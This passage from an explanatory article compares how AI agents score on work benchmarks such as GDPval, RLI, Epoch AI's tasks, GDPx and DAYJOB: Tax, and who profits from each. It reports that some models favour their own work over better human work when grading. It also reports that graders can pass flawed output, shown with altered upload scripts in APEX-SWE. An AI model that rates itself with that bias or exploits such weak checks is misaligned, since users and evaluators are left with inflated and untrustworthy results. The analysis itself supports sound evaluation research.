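|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Every model scored lower on the extended version, perhaps because Mercor's tasks are harder or its reference answers are better. But harder tasks alone wouldn't obviously explain why Fable 5 came last on the public tasks and first on the private ones. The other models, or their developers, may have learned more from the public tasks or from material made to resemble them. Or Fable 5 may be better at the kinds of work that Mercor added.

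The public tasks barely separate the other four models, whose scores are within 1.5 points of each other. On the extended version, their scores span 5.1 points.

Some GDPval tasks have also changed since they were written, because agents can search the web. Brand and Burnham found two public tasks that relied on pages no longer available. Another 5% or so assume a date that has now passed. One calls for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. An agent can now look up what happened, while the professional who wrote the reference answer had to make a forecast. A model could therefore beat the professional without being a better analyst. Tasks from real work have this problem too, but benchmark makers can prevent it by giving agents a saved copy of the web from the right date.

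### Level on an index, 17 points apart at work

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. But on Epoch AI's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the rubric items on average, 17 percentage points below Fable 5.2, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

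None of the six models in this test met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models came close in data centre analysis, where they reached the level Epoch AI would expect from a contractor. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a good reason not to use them as graders.

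The index probably misses some of this because most benchmarks need answers that are easy to grade. Hong and colleagues found in October that models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgement. In one design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but still produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while a human designer made a simple one.

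The two rounds of testing also suggest that index scores can rise without a matching rise in scores on Epoch AI's own tasks. In October, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both met 65% of the rubric items. Their successors both scored higher on the index, but only the Claude model did better on Epoch AI's tasks. This comparison assumes that the tasks and rubric were essentially the same in both rounds.

The 17-point gap is large, but it comes from only 11 tasks. If the gap varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% interval for the average gap would be about 17 points either way, so the models could be nearly equal on a larger sample of the same kind of work.

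GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released the same month, ranked the two models in the opposite order. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, but found it poor at software engineering. An employer choosing between the two models would learn more from results on the relevant kind of work than from overall scores.

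### Made-up work with a strict pass rule

Agents can also score low on tests that don't use real commissions. Agents' Last Exam, which a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, released in June 2026, has more than 1,500 tasks contributed by experts from 55 occupations. The College Fix reports that the models scored below 25%, and that every leading agent tested, including Fable 5, scored 0% on the hardest tier. Newer models may have done better.

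DAYJOB: Tax is a smaller test with more detailed materials. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) describes how tax experts turned situations from professional practice into 50 assignments and created the records, expected answers and grading criteria. Other experts reviewed each assignment in three stages. The median assignment has 30 files, and the largest has 123.

The files are deliberately awkward. In one assignment, the client believes that his company, which services industrial silos, operates only in Alabama, but the crew dispatch log shows work in five states, so the company could owe taxes in all of them. Another assignment includes a photograph of a handwritten receipt that the agent has to read and match with spending records.

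A simpler assignment shows how the experts decide what to require. Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. US homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax if they lived in the property for at least two of the five years before the sale. The agents correctly said that both dates satisfy this rule. But if the sale fell through and Anna couldn't find another buyer before about the end of August 2027, she could lose the exclusion. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned this deadline in all five of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in none of its five.

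A good adviser would probably mention the deadline, even though Anna didn't ask about it. Deciding how many such points a complete answer needs is harder, because a tax adviser could think of several other warnings. The experts had to choose which ones to include in the criteria, and another group might have chosen somewhat differently.

An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the highest pass rate at 10.8%, followed by Fable 5.1 at 9.6% and Opus 5.5 at 9.2%. If each agent made five attempts at all 50 assignments, these rates correspond to 27, 24 and 23 passes out of 250, so the order is very weak evidence of which agent is better.

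Opus 5.5 passes 21% of RLI's real projects but 9% of these invented tax assignments. Models do far better on GDPval's tasks, which experts also wrote. Whether tasks come from real work or were written for the test doesn't determine how hard the test is, and the pass rule and the type of work can matter more.

### Which jobs leave something to grade

All these tests favour work that ends in a shareable file. RLI leaves out projects that a judge can't assess by looking or listening, and GDPval leaves out occupations that are mainly physical. Both give the agent a single set of instructions and grade a single result, while people at work often have to find out what a client wants and change their plans after feedback. Confidential work is also hard to include, and removing names and private details may make the material simpler.

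Matching benchmarks with occupations, as Mercor did in October 2026 with 29 benchmarks and a list of US occupations, can reveal jobs that no benchmark covers. But it can also make coverage look better than it is, because an occupation counts as covered even if only a few tasks come from it. GDPval has five public tasks per occupation. If a model passes about half of them, the standard error for that occupation is 22 percentage points, so the score is almost useless for predicting how the model would do in the job.

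Hua and colleagues propose describing each benchmark by work activity, not just by job title. They sorted descriptions from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, into 18 activities, such as analysis and record-keeping. They also want benchmark makers to report the conditions of the work, the product that the next person needs from it, and which part of that product the grader checks.

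Hua and colleagues found that the grader always checked less than the work required in the benchmarks they examined. One task from the coding benchmark APEX-SWE involves writing a script that uploads a list of users to a storage service. Six tests check that the script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none checks that the file contains the right users. They wrote three scripts that uploaded altered data, and all three passed. One extra check caught all three. They found the same kind of weakness in 13 of the 25 public tasks of this type.

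They count this as a fault because the instructions told the agent to upload that list. They are more lenient when the missing step belongs to the wider job. For example, a GDPval task about managing a federal grant doesn't test whether the agent gets the review signed off and archived. The score is still valid for the document, but it isn't evidence that the agent can manage grants.

Kan and colleagues object to GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for a different reason. They think it's a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP or from a list of occupations, because AI will affect some fields much more than others. GDPx therefore leaves out fields such as government and real estate. This makes sense for tracking where the most expensive models are worth their price, but it's less useful for estimating how many people's jobs AI will affect, which requires testing ordinary jobs.

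Brand and Burnham expect AI systems that score higher on GDPval and RLI to be more useful in practice, but they don't think a perfect score on either would mean AI could replace whole professions. People would spend less time producing the work and more time planning it, delegating it and checking the results. Checking could take much of that time if more of the work resembles the bathroom GPT-5.5 produced.

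### Who publishes the scores

OpenAI sells some of the models it ranks on GDPval. A competitor's model ranked first in the initial results, which suggests that OpenAI didn't simply design the test to favour its own. But OpenAI chose a format in which models already did well, and companies that sell AI for office work benefit from headlines saying that AI matches professionals.

Scale AI, Mercor and Surge AI sell data and expert labour to AI developers, so they benefit when tests show that models still have a lot to learn. Mercor's finding that models do much worse on its private tasks also advertises those tasks. SemiAnalysis, which criticises GDPval, publishes a competing benchmark and sells research to subscribers. Epoch AI doesn't sell the models it tests, but it sets the standard for its own staff's work and has a stake in whether AI can replace them.

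Outsiders can check some of these tests more easily than others. Anyone can examine GDPval's 220 public tasks, and Surge AI has put DAYJOB: Tax on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets. Only 10 of RLI's 240 projects are public, so readers have to rely on the evaluators' judgment for nearly all of them.
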